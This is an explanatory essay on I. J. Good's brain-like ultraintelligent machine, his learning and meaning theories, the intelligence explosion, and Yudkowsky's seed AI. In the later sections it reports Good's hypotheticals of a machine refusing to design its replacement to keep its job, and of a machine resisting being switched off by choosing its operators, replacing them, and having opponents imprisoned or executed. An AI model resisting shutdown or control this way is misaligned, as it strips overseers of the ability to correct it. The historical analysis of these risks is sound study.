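There is no good evidence that he influenced this later work. Levy and Goldberg don't cite Good. They credit Church and Hanks with introducing this form of mutual information into language processing in 1990, though Good had proposed it as a measure of association between words by 1965. Deerwester and colleagues discussed earlier attempts to index documents by factor analysis, a related technique, but described them as starting from a square table of similarities between documents. Good started from a table of terms and documents, as Deerwester and colleagues did.

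The older mathematics explains the resemblance more simply. Stewart (1993), in *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition*, credits the decomposition to five mathematicians born in the nineteenth century, including James Joseph Sylvester, whose theorem Good used to match his eigenvalues. Mutual information was already part of information theory, and Good cited a 1961 textbook by Robert Fano for its definition. Later researchers who wanted to relate words that rarely or never occur together could have combined the same tools without reading Good.

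## How would the machine learn, and how would it grasp meaning?

In Good's theory, recall depends on how strongly neurons connect within and between assemblies. A brain-like network has too many connections for a designer to set by hand, so the machine would have to find suitable strengths through experience. Good proposed a rule for how each connection changes with use. He expected a human teacher to supply much of the experience, and he thought the network could learn the meanings of words and statements in the process.

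### The rule for a single synapse

Each artificial synapse has one of a few possible strengths. When a synapse helps to activate or inhibit a neuron, which Good counted as successful use, its strength has a small probability of rising one step. When a synapse has gone unused for a certain length of time, its strength has a small probability of falling one step.

Suppose that four synapses each have five possible strengths, from 1 to 5, and all start at 2. Each successful use gives a synapse a one-in-ten chance of moving up. Five uses followed by a long idle period might go like this:

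| Synapse | Start | Use 1 | Use 2 | Use 3 | Use 4 | Use 5 | After long disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Nobody could predict which synapses would change, but this hardly matters in an assembly with many millions of them. Among a million such synapses, one use would strengthen about 100,000, give or take a few hundred. After five uses, about 41% would have been strengthened at least once.

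If every use strengthened a synapse, all four would reach maximum strength after three uses, and the same would soon happen throughout the network. Good supposed that assemblies last half a second and that each takes up a thirtieth of the cortex. Two given neurons would then belong to the same assembly by chance about once every seven and a half minutes, so a synapse between them with ten possible strengths could go from weakest to strongest in little more than an hour.

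Good believed that changes this fast would make the machine useless, since its memories consist of differences in synapse strength. A deterministic rule could work if only a very small fraction of the machine were active at any moment, but he considered that uneconomical. As a further safeguard, he assumed that a stronger synapse is less likely to strengthen when used and more likely to weaken when unused.

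The rule also explains some familiar facts about memory. When someone retells a story many times, the main assemblies stay strong, but some of the weaker subassemblies lose their connections and drop out. The story gets simpler and more stereotyped, and so do any embellishments the person has added. Good thought that people can tell real events from imaginary ones because memories of real events have strong links to assemblies close to the senses. As these links weaken, childhood memories come to resemble fiction.

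Like Hebb's rule, this one doesn't depend on reward. Good also wanted a teacher's rewards and punishments to change the synapses, but he didn't work out how the two processes fit together. One simple possibility is that a reward makes an upward step more likely at the synapses that have just been active.

### Can such synapses hold memories?

Theorists in the 1980s often assumed that synapses could grow stronger without limit. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) recounts how this assumption failed when a project led by Daniel Amit tried to put a neural network on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store practically nothing.

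To see why, take a synapse with only two strengths, and suppose that each new memory resets it with probability q. A memory initially leaves its mark on a fraction q of the synapses, and each later memory erases a fraction q of the marks that remain. After t later memories, Fusi calculates, the surviving trace is proportional to

q(1 − q)^t

The table compares a fast synapse with one that changes a tenth as often.

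| Later memories | Trace if q = 0.1 | Trace if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.004 |

This supports Good's demand for small probabilities, because synapses that change slowly keep old memories longer. But Good didn't mention that slow change also makes each new memory start out faint, possibly too faint to retrieve.

The number of memories a network can hold grows only as the logarithm of its number of synapses if the synapses are fast, but can grow as the square root if they are slow. For a million synapses, ignoring constant factors, that means about 14 memories versus 1,000. According to Fusi, dividing each synapse's strength into m steps multiplies the capacity by at most m², so ten steps would multiply it by at most 100, and it would still grow only logarithmically.

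Amit and Fusi (1994), in *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses*, found only one way around the logarithmic limit, which was to adjust the network's settings to its number of neurons. These settings include the probabilities that a synapse changes and the fraction of neurons that each memory activates. If that fraction is low and weakening balances strengthening, even synapses with only two possible strengths can store memories with the best possible efficiency. Good's rule has small probabilities and steps in both directions, but he based the active fraction on the game of Twenty Questions and didn't vary it with the size of the network.

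Good was right that synapses must be able to weaken. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* explains that if they can only strengthen, they all end up strong and the network can't retrieve anything. *Synaptic encoding of temporal contiguity* uses an upward step almost identical to his, in which a synapse with several possible strengths moves up one level with a fixed probability. But in that model a synapse can also strengthen when the receiving neuron becomes active one time step after the sending neuron, so the connections record the order of events, which Good thought was unnecessary.

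Later work casts more doubt on his safeguard. In the cascade model, which Fusi and colleagues proposed in 2005, a strengthened synapse that receives another signal to strengthen becomes harder to weaken rather than stronger. Some synapses therefore learn quickly while others retain old memories. With N synapses, both the initial strength of a memory and its lifetime grow as the square root of N, which neither fast nor slow synapses achieve alone. Good, by contrast, made strong synapses easier to weaken. Fusi cites evidence that real synapses become more resistant to weakening after a long series of strengthenings. The comparison isn't exact, because Good's synapses weaken through disuse and the cascade model's weaken when new memories overwrite old ones, but it suggests that his safeguard would make the machine lose some of its oldest memories.

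A machine's designer can give its synapses discrete strengths whether or not the brain's synapses have them. Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that discrete synapses store about as much as continuous, unbounded ones when the number of synapses per neuron is below a critical value. That value is comparable to the numbers found in biology.

The evidence about real synapses is mixed. *STDP in a Bistable Synapse Model Based on CaMKII* describes experiments in which single synapses in the hippocampus, a brain structure that helps form memories, changed in all-or-none steps. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimates that a typical dendritic spine, a small bump where many synapses form, has between 4 and 10 distinguishable states. But *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical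 pyramidal neurons* lists several quantitative studies of the cortex that found no sign of separate categories. These findings are compatible, since sizes could vary continuously but still be too imprecise for more than a few to be distinguishable.

### Bringing up the machine

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 building a child-like machine and educating it, and Good also expected his machine's instruction to resemble a child's. Knowing some semantics, the study of meaning, would help the teacher, but not necessarily more than it would help a child's teacher. The machine would need to handle ordinary language very well so that the teacher could teach it quickly and it could later teach the teacher.

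Good gave the machine senses and limbs because a person would do much of the teaching. Because "the activity of a robot is concrete", as he put it, a teacher can point to an object, watch the machine reach for it, and reward or correct the movement.

Good's account of how a baby learns its first words suggests how the machine might be taught. A baby is born with a tendency to exercise its voice. Good assumed that the brain has pleasure centres, which usually become active when the baby makes a sound that matches one it has recently heard. Parents add to the reward by paying attention when the baby pronounces a new speech sound. Assemblies form first for the simplest sounds, then for syllables and short words. The assembly for a word shares subassemblies with the assemblies for its sounds and for experiences such as the taste of milk.

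Good thought that a child regards its first words as properties of objects, much like their look, smell or feel. If the child says something close to "milk" and points in roughly the right direction, milk is more likely to appear. In a friendly environment its arrival is usually pleasant, so the child has a reason to use the word again. The word works like an index term that retrieves an object instead of a document.

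The child would have to estimate both how likely people are to use a certain word for an object and how likely they are to mean that object when they use the word. The two probabilities can be very different. Suppose a child hears people call a spaniel "dog" 18 times and "spaniel" twice, and hears them call other dogs "dog" 80 times. The chance that people call a spaniel "dog" is 90%, but the chance that "dog" refers to a spaniel is 18 in 98, or about 18%. Good imagined an ideal dictionary that would list both probabilities for every word and object.

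Before any of this can happen, the child has to become familiar with objects and sounds. Good thought this ability was more remarkable than anything that comes later in a child's intellectual development, though not much more remarkable than what lower animals can do. If so, he concluded, most of the struggle would be to build a machine "with the intelligence of an ape". In 1962 he had set the main hurdle lower, at the latent intelligence of a small lizard.

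Good presented this as an opinion. It implies that conversation with a teacher, the part of the machine's upbringing he described most fully, would come after most of the difficult work. In the earlier stage, the machine would depend on the designer to have chosen the right settings for the network.

### What would the machine do in its sleep?

Good suggested that one function of sleep might be to replay the day's most interesting sequences of assemblies and consolidate them. Fully active assemblies inhibit half-formed subassemblies while a person is awake, but during sleep the subassemblies have time to organise themselves and grow stronger. The sleeping brain might also search for clumps of related ideas and improve its probability estimates, which would fit the advice to "sleep on a problem".

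He explained dreams in a similar way. A dreaming cortex may not have enough energy to sustain many full assemblies, so more subassemblies can be active, in less logical combinations. Because this activity is weak, waking thoughts easily erase it. Good thought the machine might also benefit from periods of comparative rest, though not from being switched off.

Replay would also make up for how rarely synapses change under his learning rule. With the one-in-ten chance used above, a single experience strengthens 10% of the synapses involved. If the network replays it ten times that night, about 69% of them will have been strengthened at least once.

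Evidence for replay came in 1994, when Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported recordings from the hippocampus of rats. Cells that had fired together while the rats moved around were more likely to fire together in the sleep that followed than in the sleep before. This supports Good's conjecture that sleep revives the day's activity. But the result concerned cells firing together, so it didn't show that the brain repeats whole sequences in order or chooses the most interesting ones. The recordings also came from the hippocampus, whereas Good's assemblies are in the cortex.

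Replay seems to matter for memory. *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi, 2026) cites recent work that associates disrupted replay with a decline in memory. *Sharp-Wave Ripples Orchestrate the Induction of Synaptic Plasticity* tests more directly whether replayed activity can change synapses. One reactivated pattern of firing strengthened a connection in the hippocampus. The pattern included several events in which a cell on one side of the connection fired less than 30 milliseconds before one on the other. When the experimenters removed the ten pulses that completed these events, the connection no longer got stronger. This fits Good's idea that a synapse gains strength by helping to fire a neuron. But these events alone didn't strengthen the connection either, so real synapses need something more than his rule requires.

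Marinari and colleagues found a benefit from artificial dreaming that works in the opposite way from Good's replay. They simulated a network of 200 two-state neurons whose synapses had a maximum strength. Such a network can settle into false patterns, which are stable but match none of its memories. In the dreaming phase, the network starts from a random state and settles into a pattern, and the program then slightly weakens the connections that support it. The network settles into false patterns more often than into well-learned memories, so dreaming mostly removes the false ones. In heavily loaded networks, the right amount of dreaming raised the number of retrievable memories from about 10 to about 30.

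This result complicates Good's proposal, though it comes from a very simple model. He assumed that the half-formed groups that become active during sleep should be strengthened. Some might be the beginnings of useful new ideas, but others could be accidental mixtures of old memories, and strengthening all of them would make the machine worse at recall.

### Ways to represent meaning

A network could learn to produce the right word without being able to use what someone tells it. Good wanted the machine to operate with the meanings of statements, so it had to represent those meanings physically, and he considered several ways it could do this.

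One option is to represent a statement's meaning by the class of all statements equivalent to it. Because this representation refers only to language, it would suit a machine that reasons but has little contact with the world. But the class would be unwieldy, and equivalence in ordinary language rarely holds through a chain of substitutions. "Slim" can often replace "slender", "slender" can replace "thin", and "thin" can replace "skinny", but calling someone skinny is not the same as calling them slim.

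A more compact option is to choose one statement to stand for the whole class. The designer would need a "canonical language", in which every statement can be reduced to one standard form. For example, "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" would become the same formula. Good thought that such a language would go most of the way towards perfect machine translation of technical literature. But he expected it to be extremely difficult to design, and perhaps logically impossible, and said it might take an ultraintelligent machine to do it.

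Behaviourist psychologists took a statement's meaning to be its effects on what people do. Good found this useful for educating a machine but not for designing one, because the designer has to decide what happens inside the machine.

Good preferred to use a neural network, which might learn semantics through reward and punishment, much as a child does, because a designer who used a canonical language would first have to solve all the problems of semantics. He offered the subassembly theory to make this plausible, but he claimed only that it gave "some at least intuitive justification", and he had no experiment in which a network had learned the meaning of anything.

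### How to recognise a cow

The meaning of even a single word can be hard to pin down. The philosopher John Wisdom had pointed out that people call something a cow if it has enough of a cow's properties, though perhaps no single property is essential. Good turned this into a rule about probabilities. An object belongs to the class of cows if

f(p₁, p₂, …, pₘ) > 0

where each p is the probability that the object has a certain quality.

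He did not specify the function f. As a simple case, suppose it adds the probabilities and subtracts 2. A walker sees an animal behind a hedge and gives a probability of 0.9 to a brown hide, 0.7 to a tail, 0.6 to four legs and 0.1 to horns. The total is 2.3, so f is 0.3 and the animal counts as a cow, even though it probably has no horns.

Each of these probabilities depends in turn on simpler qualities, and the reasoning can be circular. In Good's example, a brown patch is more likely to be a cow if it has four leg-like protuberances than if it has six. But a protuberance is more likely to be a leg if it's attached to something that looks like a cow than to something that looks like a table. If the walker therefore raises the probability of four legs to 0.8, f rises to 0.5.

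Good inferred that the layered structure of the cortex can't fully explain recognition, because information has to flow down from "cow" to "leg" as well as up. If the machine used this kind of loop, it could treat the legs as evidence of a cow and then the cow as evidence of the legs. A weak first guess could then turn into a confident mistake, unless something stopped the machine from counting the same evidence twice.

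### A formula for the meaning of a statement

Good extended this approach to whole statements. What a statement means to a listener, he suggested, lies in how it changes the listener's later thoughts. Let S be the statement, H the sequence of thoughts the listener has just had, and G the listener's frame of mind. For each possible next thought A, he compared its probability if someone has told the listener S with its probability if someone has told the listener that S is false:

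log [P(A | H, G, S) / P(A | H, G, not S)]

The statement's meaning is the complete set of these values, for every A, H and G. Suppose a shopper on the way to buy bread hears that the shop is shut. With invented probabilities and base-2 logarithms, part of the meaning might be:

| Next thought | If told it's shut | If told it isn't shut | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going home | 60% | 15% | 2 |
| Finding some money | 5% | 40% | −3 |
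| The weather | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The denial of a statement has the same values with the signs reversed, as one would hope.

Good compared hearing S with not hearing anything to measure a statement's effectiveness. He rejected this comparison as a measure of meaning because it depends on what the listener already believes. If the shopper has already seen that the shop is dark and locked, hearing S may change nothing, but S still means the same thing.

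The formula doesn't completely remove this dependence. A listener who is certain that two and two make four will react to a denial mainly by wondering about the speaker's honesty or sanity, so the values would partly reflect those thoughts. Good limited the formula to listeners with no reason to doubt what someone tells them, but such a listener is hard to imagine in this case. He called the formula "a reasonable first approximation" and suggested replacing its logarithms with his measure of how strongly one event tends to cause another.

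Neither the machine nor its designer would calculate these values, because there are far too many possible thoughts and sequences of thoughts. The formula describes what a network has to achieve. Good thought the meaning would physically consist of the subassemblies that stay active after the listener has taken in the statement. Two statements have similar meanings if they leave similar sets of subassemblies active, or if different sets have similar effects.

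### The economy of meaning

People often remember what a text meant long after they have forgotten its wording. Good thought this saves storage, and he treated understanding as the last stage of regeneration, in which the listener replaces the words with their meaning.

To show how large the saving could be, he imagined that people can express every proposition in a hundred different ways, and that the brain stores each wording separately. To connect one proposition with another, the brain would have to link each of the hundred wordings of the first to each of the hundred wordings of the second:

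100 × 100 = 10,000 links

If the brain stores each proposition once, by its meaning, it needs only one link between two related propositions. Assuming 100 wordings per proposition, this reduces the number of stored items by a factor of 100 and the number of links by a factor of 10,000. Good admitted that 100 was a pure guess, but even with ten wordings per proposition, one link would replace a hundred. The links matter most in long-term recall, because a person usually needs to have several other facts in mind to remember one.

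The calculation leaves out the links needed to get from the words to the meaning. Suppose that a machine stores a million propositions, with ten million links between them. It also needs a link from each wording to its proposition, which adds another 100 million. The total is 110 million links, compared with 100 billion if it stored every wording separately. The saving is therefore about 900-fold, which is still large.

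A canonical language would save just as much, since it also gives each proposition a single form. Economy is therefore a good reason for the machine to represent meanings, but not a reason to choose a neural network over a formal language. Good chose a network because he believed it could learn semantics for itself.

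## How was the machine to lead to an intelligence explosion?

Once people had built and taught the first ultraintelligent machine, Good expected machines to take over the work of designing machines. He left some steps of his argument for the explosion unstated. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
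3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer too, so it can design a better one still, and so on.
6. The improvements stay large enough, and come quickly and cheaply enough, to take machines far beyond the first one.
7. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

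Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 4 has a small gap, because the definition compares the machine with any one person, while a large team would presumably have built it over many years. A machine could be a better engineer than each member of the team and still not match all of them together. Good had a partial answer in his 1962 essay. He thought several machines could link up and act as one, whereas human committees have to communicate through "the slow medium of speech".

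Step 6 needs much more than the definition, which says how the first machine compares with people but not how hard it is to improve on that machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first machine has an ability of 100 and designs a successor with an ability of 120. What happens next depends on whether the gains shrink:

| Machine | If each gain is half the last | If each machine is 20% better |
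|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 120 | 120 |
| Third | 130 | 144 |
| Fourth | 135 | 173 |
| Fifth | 137.5 | 207 |
| Sixth | 138.75 | 249 |

Every machine in both columns designs a better one, but the machines in the first column never reach 140. The time each redesign takes also matters. If the first takes a year, the five redesigns take less than two years in total when each takes half as long as the one before, and 31 years when each takes twice as long.

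The intelligence explosion was the step in Good's argument that he supported least, but he was most emphatic about it. He wrote in 1959 that one would "clearly" occur, and in 1962 and 1965 that one would "unquestionably" occur.

Good considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling. In 1962 he conceded that machines might be "merely fantastically useful" for jobs like retrieving information, and that their music and poetry might seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case, he thought, the main hope of explosive progress would be specially bred men and women, who might find a way past the ceiling for machines. He regarded it as "odds on" that the ceiling doesn't exist. But this ceiling is below the level of gifted people, so even if Good was right about it, there could be another one above that level.

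An editorial note after this passage suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, with psychical research as its example. Step 6 would fail if designing better machines were such a problem.

Good may have needed less than step 6 suggests. In an endnote to the 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before. A few rounds of improvement might be enough for that, even if the gains then stopped. He presented his claim that people need never invent anything else as a consequence of an explosion, but it doesn't depend on one, because a single machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity is already better at inventing.

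### Designing the next machine

In all three of Good's early accounts, improvement comes mainly from one machine designing another. In the 1959 version, people have a good enough machine design a better one, then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work.

In the more detailed 1962 version, people first educate the machine, then "teach it its own construction", and then ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. The machine apparently wouldn't know how it was built unless someone told it. Good expected costs to fall as the machines got bigger, which would help with step 6, but he gave no reason for this.

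In his accounts of the explosion, Good doesn't mention how the second machine would be educated. If it's another neural network, knowing how the first one was built isn't enough to reproduce its abilities, since those depend on connection strengths it acquired through experience. Either someone copies the strengths, which may not work if the new network has a different layout, or the new machine has to learn from the beginning. If every generation needed a long education, that would greatly slow the explosion.

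The first machine's successors might not be networks. Good wrote in 1965 that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His theory of the brain therefore applied only to the first machine.

Good's remark about doubling the cost of a human-level machine applies to the period before the explosion, when people are still paying for a bigger machine. It doesn't bear on how much the machine could then improve on itself.

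### A machine that enlarges itself

Good twice considered a machine that refuses to design its own replacement. In 1965 he took the example from a science fiction story, in which the machine doesn't want to lose its job. He thought this problem could be overcome, since the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". In 1962 his solution had been to let a selfish machine improve itself, "for example, by becoming larger".

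Self-enlargement is a form of self-improvement. If a network adds a million artificial neurons, learns to use them, and becomes better at deciding what to add next, it goes through the whole cycle without designing a successor. Both of Good's examples involve hardware, though the words "for example" leave room for other methods. The equipment could include an ordinary computer with programs that the machine might rewrite, but Good didn't mention rewriting them. He suggested self-enlargement only as a fallback, in case a machine objected to the usual method.

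Barrat describes a machine that keeps making itself smarter. Repeated enlargement could lead to such a machine, but he gives this fallback more prominence than Good did.

### Learning to learn

A definition in the 1959 lecture comes closest to recursive self-improvement in Good's early work. An organisation has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it, and it learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in a way that tends to improve the procedure. Good called the method for making these changes a procedure of type II. Learning of type II means using experience to improve that method, "and so on" to higher types.

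A network's trainer might correct its mistakes by lowering the weight of each active connection by 0.1. Changing the weights is ordinary learning. If the corrections keep overshooting, so that fixing one mistake causes another, the network might reduce their size to 0.05. This would be learning of type II, because the network would have improved the way it learns. Learning of type III would improve the way it chooses the size of its corrections.

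Good had the brain in mind, though his definition also allows a program to do all this by rewriting its own code. He conjectured that successive layers of the cortex correspond, to some extent, to higher and higher types of learning. A brain-like network could therefore have several types of learning while the basic rules for its neurons stay the same. In the lecture, Good didn't connect the definition with the explosion, which he described several pages later as machines designing machines.

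Good also suggested that a machine could reward itself. If it could detect that it had found a better way to classify its experiences, it could reinforce the procedures that had produced that classification. It could then sometimes improve without producing an outward response for a teacher to judge, much as a child enjoys understanding something for its own sake.

The difficulty is knowing which classifications are better. In 1962 Good proposed checking whether the members of a class resemble one another in ways that the machine didn't use to form the class. For example, a machine might group animals by whether they have feathers, then find that the feathered ones also tend to have beaks and lay eggs. This suggests that the class is useful, so the machine should reinforce the process that produced it and start using beaks and eggs as evidence too, with small weights at first. In 1959 Good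 had also wanted the machine to favour simple hypotheses, and stressed that some measure of simplicity was important even if it was "nowhere near optimal".

Self-reward changes how strongly a machine relies on certain circuits or procedures. It doesn't require the machine to read or edit a program, and the criterion for a good classification could stay fixed. Self-reward would let the machine do more of its learning unsupervised, which might speed up its education, but it wouldn't by itself produce a better design.

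### Self-replicating networks in *2001*

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky were advisers on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the book mentions both men. The wiki also connects the film with self-replicating machines.

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, the computer HAL exists because Minsky and Good work out in the 1980s how to generate self-replicating neural networks automatically, which lets people grow artificial brains. This is fiction about a future decade, so it isn't evidence that Good had proposed such networks, though it suggests that Clarke associated him with brain-like ones. Self-replication also wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, since a network can copy itself without improving.

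### The critical size

Good thought in 1959 that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to "the critical size". The transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would then be very short. He didn't define the critical size, but from the context he seems to have meant the point at which a machine can design a better one.

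The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same phrase ten years earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes a 1949 lecture in which von Neumann argued that simple automata can only build automata simpler than themselves. He thought that automata above a critical size could build more complex ones with "higher potentialities", and that the process could become explosive. Warren McCulloch described von Neumann's proposal in 1952 and added that because such a machine could learn, it could make other machines better adapted to their environment.

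Von Neumann and McCulloch both came close to Good's argument, but von Neumann was writing about complexity and McCulloch about adaptation, and a machine can become more complex or better adapted without becoming more intelligent. Good made intelligence the quality that grows because it is also what a designer needs. Turing, whom lukeprog also quotes, predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He based this prediction on machines learning and improving their abilities, and did not assume, as Good did, that they would design better machines.

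It isn't clear when Good first had the idea. Barrat dates it to about 1962, two years after IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, but Good had already described the explosion in his IBM lecture of December 1958. In 1962 and 1965 he also referred readers to a book review he had published in 1951. According to Barrat, Good told Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that looking into neural networks had prompted him to write the 1965 essay. That may well be true of the essay, but he already had the idea of an explosion by then.

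Good wanted a longer transition, to give people a chance to adapt. He therefore considered work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers especially important. Presumably such programs would be useful well before anyone had a brain-like machine of the critical size, so society would get some practice with moderately intelligent machines. But the same work might lead to a machine of that size sooner, and Good didn't discuss which effect would be larger.

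By 1965 Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and machines working very closely together would probably achieve the best intellectual feats. A chess player, for instance, could supply the imagination and leave routine calculation to the computer.

### When did Good expect it?

In his 1962 essay, Good guessed that "all this" would happen in 1978, in line with the estimate in his IBM lecture. In 1965 he was more cautious, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still suggested that it would take a few decades. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which were still to come.

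Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine by 1978 or by the end of the century. This counts against Good's judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't test his argument about what would happen once it existed.

### Would the machine cooperate?

As early as 1959, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He didn't explain how to give a machine an aim, though in 1962 he answered the objection that machines can't have motives by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they have them.

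Good's 1965 essay requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was relying on the machine to work out how to control it, so it would need to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so. People would also have to judge whether its advice was honest, even though by definition it would be much better at argument than they were.

Good saw part of this difficulty by 1970. His 1965 essay had the machine's advice keeping people in control, but he now described how that advice could lead them to lose it. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he considered the suggestion that people could be ready to switch off the power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, recommend paying them well, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed,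 and eventually imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

Good proposed an association to consider the dangers, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon justified starting, because the consequences would be enormous.

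Good had concerns beyond human survival. In 1965 he asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete. In 1970 he imagined a world where machines that weren't conscious had replaced people. He gave this "zombie" world a value of zero, which he considered better than societies in which most people had lived in misery.

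In "Ethical Machines" (1982), Good asked how to design a machine that behaves ethically when philosophers hadn't agreed on ethics after 2,500 years. He thought nobody could rule out the approach of building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve the philosophical problems. This has the same weakness as the docility condition, because people would be depending on the machine to behave well before they had settled what good behaviour was.

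### From survival to extinction

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 essay, that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He explained that he had written it during the Cold War and now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He compared people to lemmings, and thought international competition made it impossible for them to prevent the machines from taking over.

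In 1962 Good had been much more hopeful about international rivalry. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. But if America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two machines would hold a summit, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this "a possible route to world government".

Barrat describes the 1998 remark as a U-turn. Good had changed his mind about the likely outcome, but he had named extermination as a possibility almost 40 years earlier, and in 1965 he had admitted that an ultraintelligent machine might make the human race redundant. The only reason the biography gives for the change concerns whether competing countries would be able to stop, not how machines improve.

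## What is a seed AI, and how does it differ from Good's machine?

A seed AI is meant to improve itself from the start, mainly by rewriting its own code. Good treated self-improvement as a fallback, and expected his machine to do it by adding equipment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the idea of a seed AI, became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

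Yudkowsky (1998) used the term "seed AI" when he announced a half-finished design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of its alternative titles. In November 1999 he told a mailing list that he had invented the term. He defined a seed AI as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code (the program text that programmers write), and a correspondent asked how he would make a program "understand" anything.

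Many ordinary programs alter code without understanding it. An optimising compiler, for example, translates source code into instructions for the processor and rearranges them so that the program runs faster. Programmers can run a compiler on its own code, but it then runs out of changes to make, because running faster doesn't make it better at finding improvements.

Yudkowsky gave fuller accounts in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a short book he released online in May 2001, and in a long paper the following year.

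### How small is the seed?

LessWrong's article *Seed AI* describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites itself "without human intervention" until it reaches or passes human level. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, disagreed on both points. He denied that a seed AI could avoid the hard problem of general intelligence by "bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". He thought people would first have to build a mind that worked, however feebly, and would then do most of the improving for a long time. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

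Most of the 2002 paper is about the first mind, which has five levels: code, sensory modalities (systems that handle one kind of input, such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky expected an AI's mind to be about as complex as a human one, though less messy. He warned that a primitive mind isn't necessarily simple, and he blamed much of AI's past failure on the search for a single key to intelligence.

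A seed AI could still be small compared with a brain. Yudkowsky pointed out that 750 megabytes of DNA can specify a system that learns and reasons. He put the number of synapses in a brain at a hundred trillion. At one byte per synapse, recording their strengths would take 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times the size of the DNA. The comparison is rough, since a genome also needs a living cell and years of experience to produce an adult mind. But it gives some reason to think a program could be much smaller than what it grows into. Yudkowsky didn't say how long the program would be.

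He allowed one exception. Evolution produced intelligence without being intelligent itself, so in theory an unintelligent program might do the same. He found this possibility disturbing because he couldn't think of a way to give such a program anything like human morals.

### The improvement cycle

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) lists the early steps. Programmers get the parts of the AI to work separately, then get them to work together to produce a single thought that the programmers planned in advance. They write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept would be useful, to see whether it can form the concept itself.

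In the background of a seed AI, simple routines improve one another without any real thinking. The model for this was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, whose rules of thumb could modify other rules of thumb. Good would have called this learning of type II, since it improves the method of improvement.

Once the AI has a little general intelligence, it can start to work on itself deliberately. In the 2002 paper the cycle goes roughly like this:

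1. The programmers choose a small component and give the AI a clear measure of how well it works.
2. The AI finds a change that scores better and makes it. It is now partly the author of that component.
3. The change makes the AI slightly better at its other work, including programming.
4. The AI goes back to components it has already improved and may notice possibilities it missed before.
5. If these make it able to find yet more improvements, the cycle continues. If they don't, the AI has to wait until its programmers improve it.

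Suppose the AI speeds up the component that fetches its memories, so it can compare twice as many designs in an hour. One of the extra designs might be a better way to fetch memories. If so, the first improvement has led to a second one in the same component. But if the AI understands only three or four of its components, it will soon run out of such improvements.

Yudkowsky therefore expected programmers to dominate the early work. At first the AI would help them no more than an optimising compiler does. Next it would improve a few components without noticeably speeding up the project. It would then do a significant share of the work while the programmers supplied nearly all the creativity. Eventually it would make the same kinds of improvement as they did, but less well. He ended his list of stages there because the field treated anything further as taboo, though he named the obvious next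 steps, in which the AI matches and then surpasses its programmers.

Yudkowsky thought an AI might overtake people at programming while it was still behind them in other ways. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have no sense organ for code. An AI could have a sense for code, as people have one for shapes and colours, and it wouldn't get bored.

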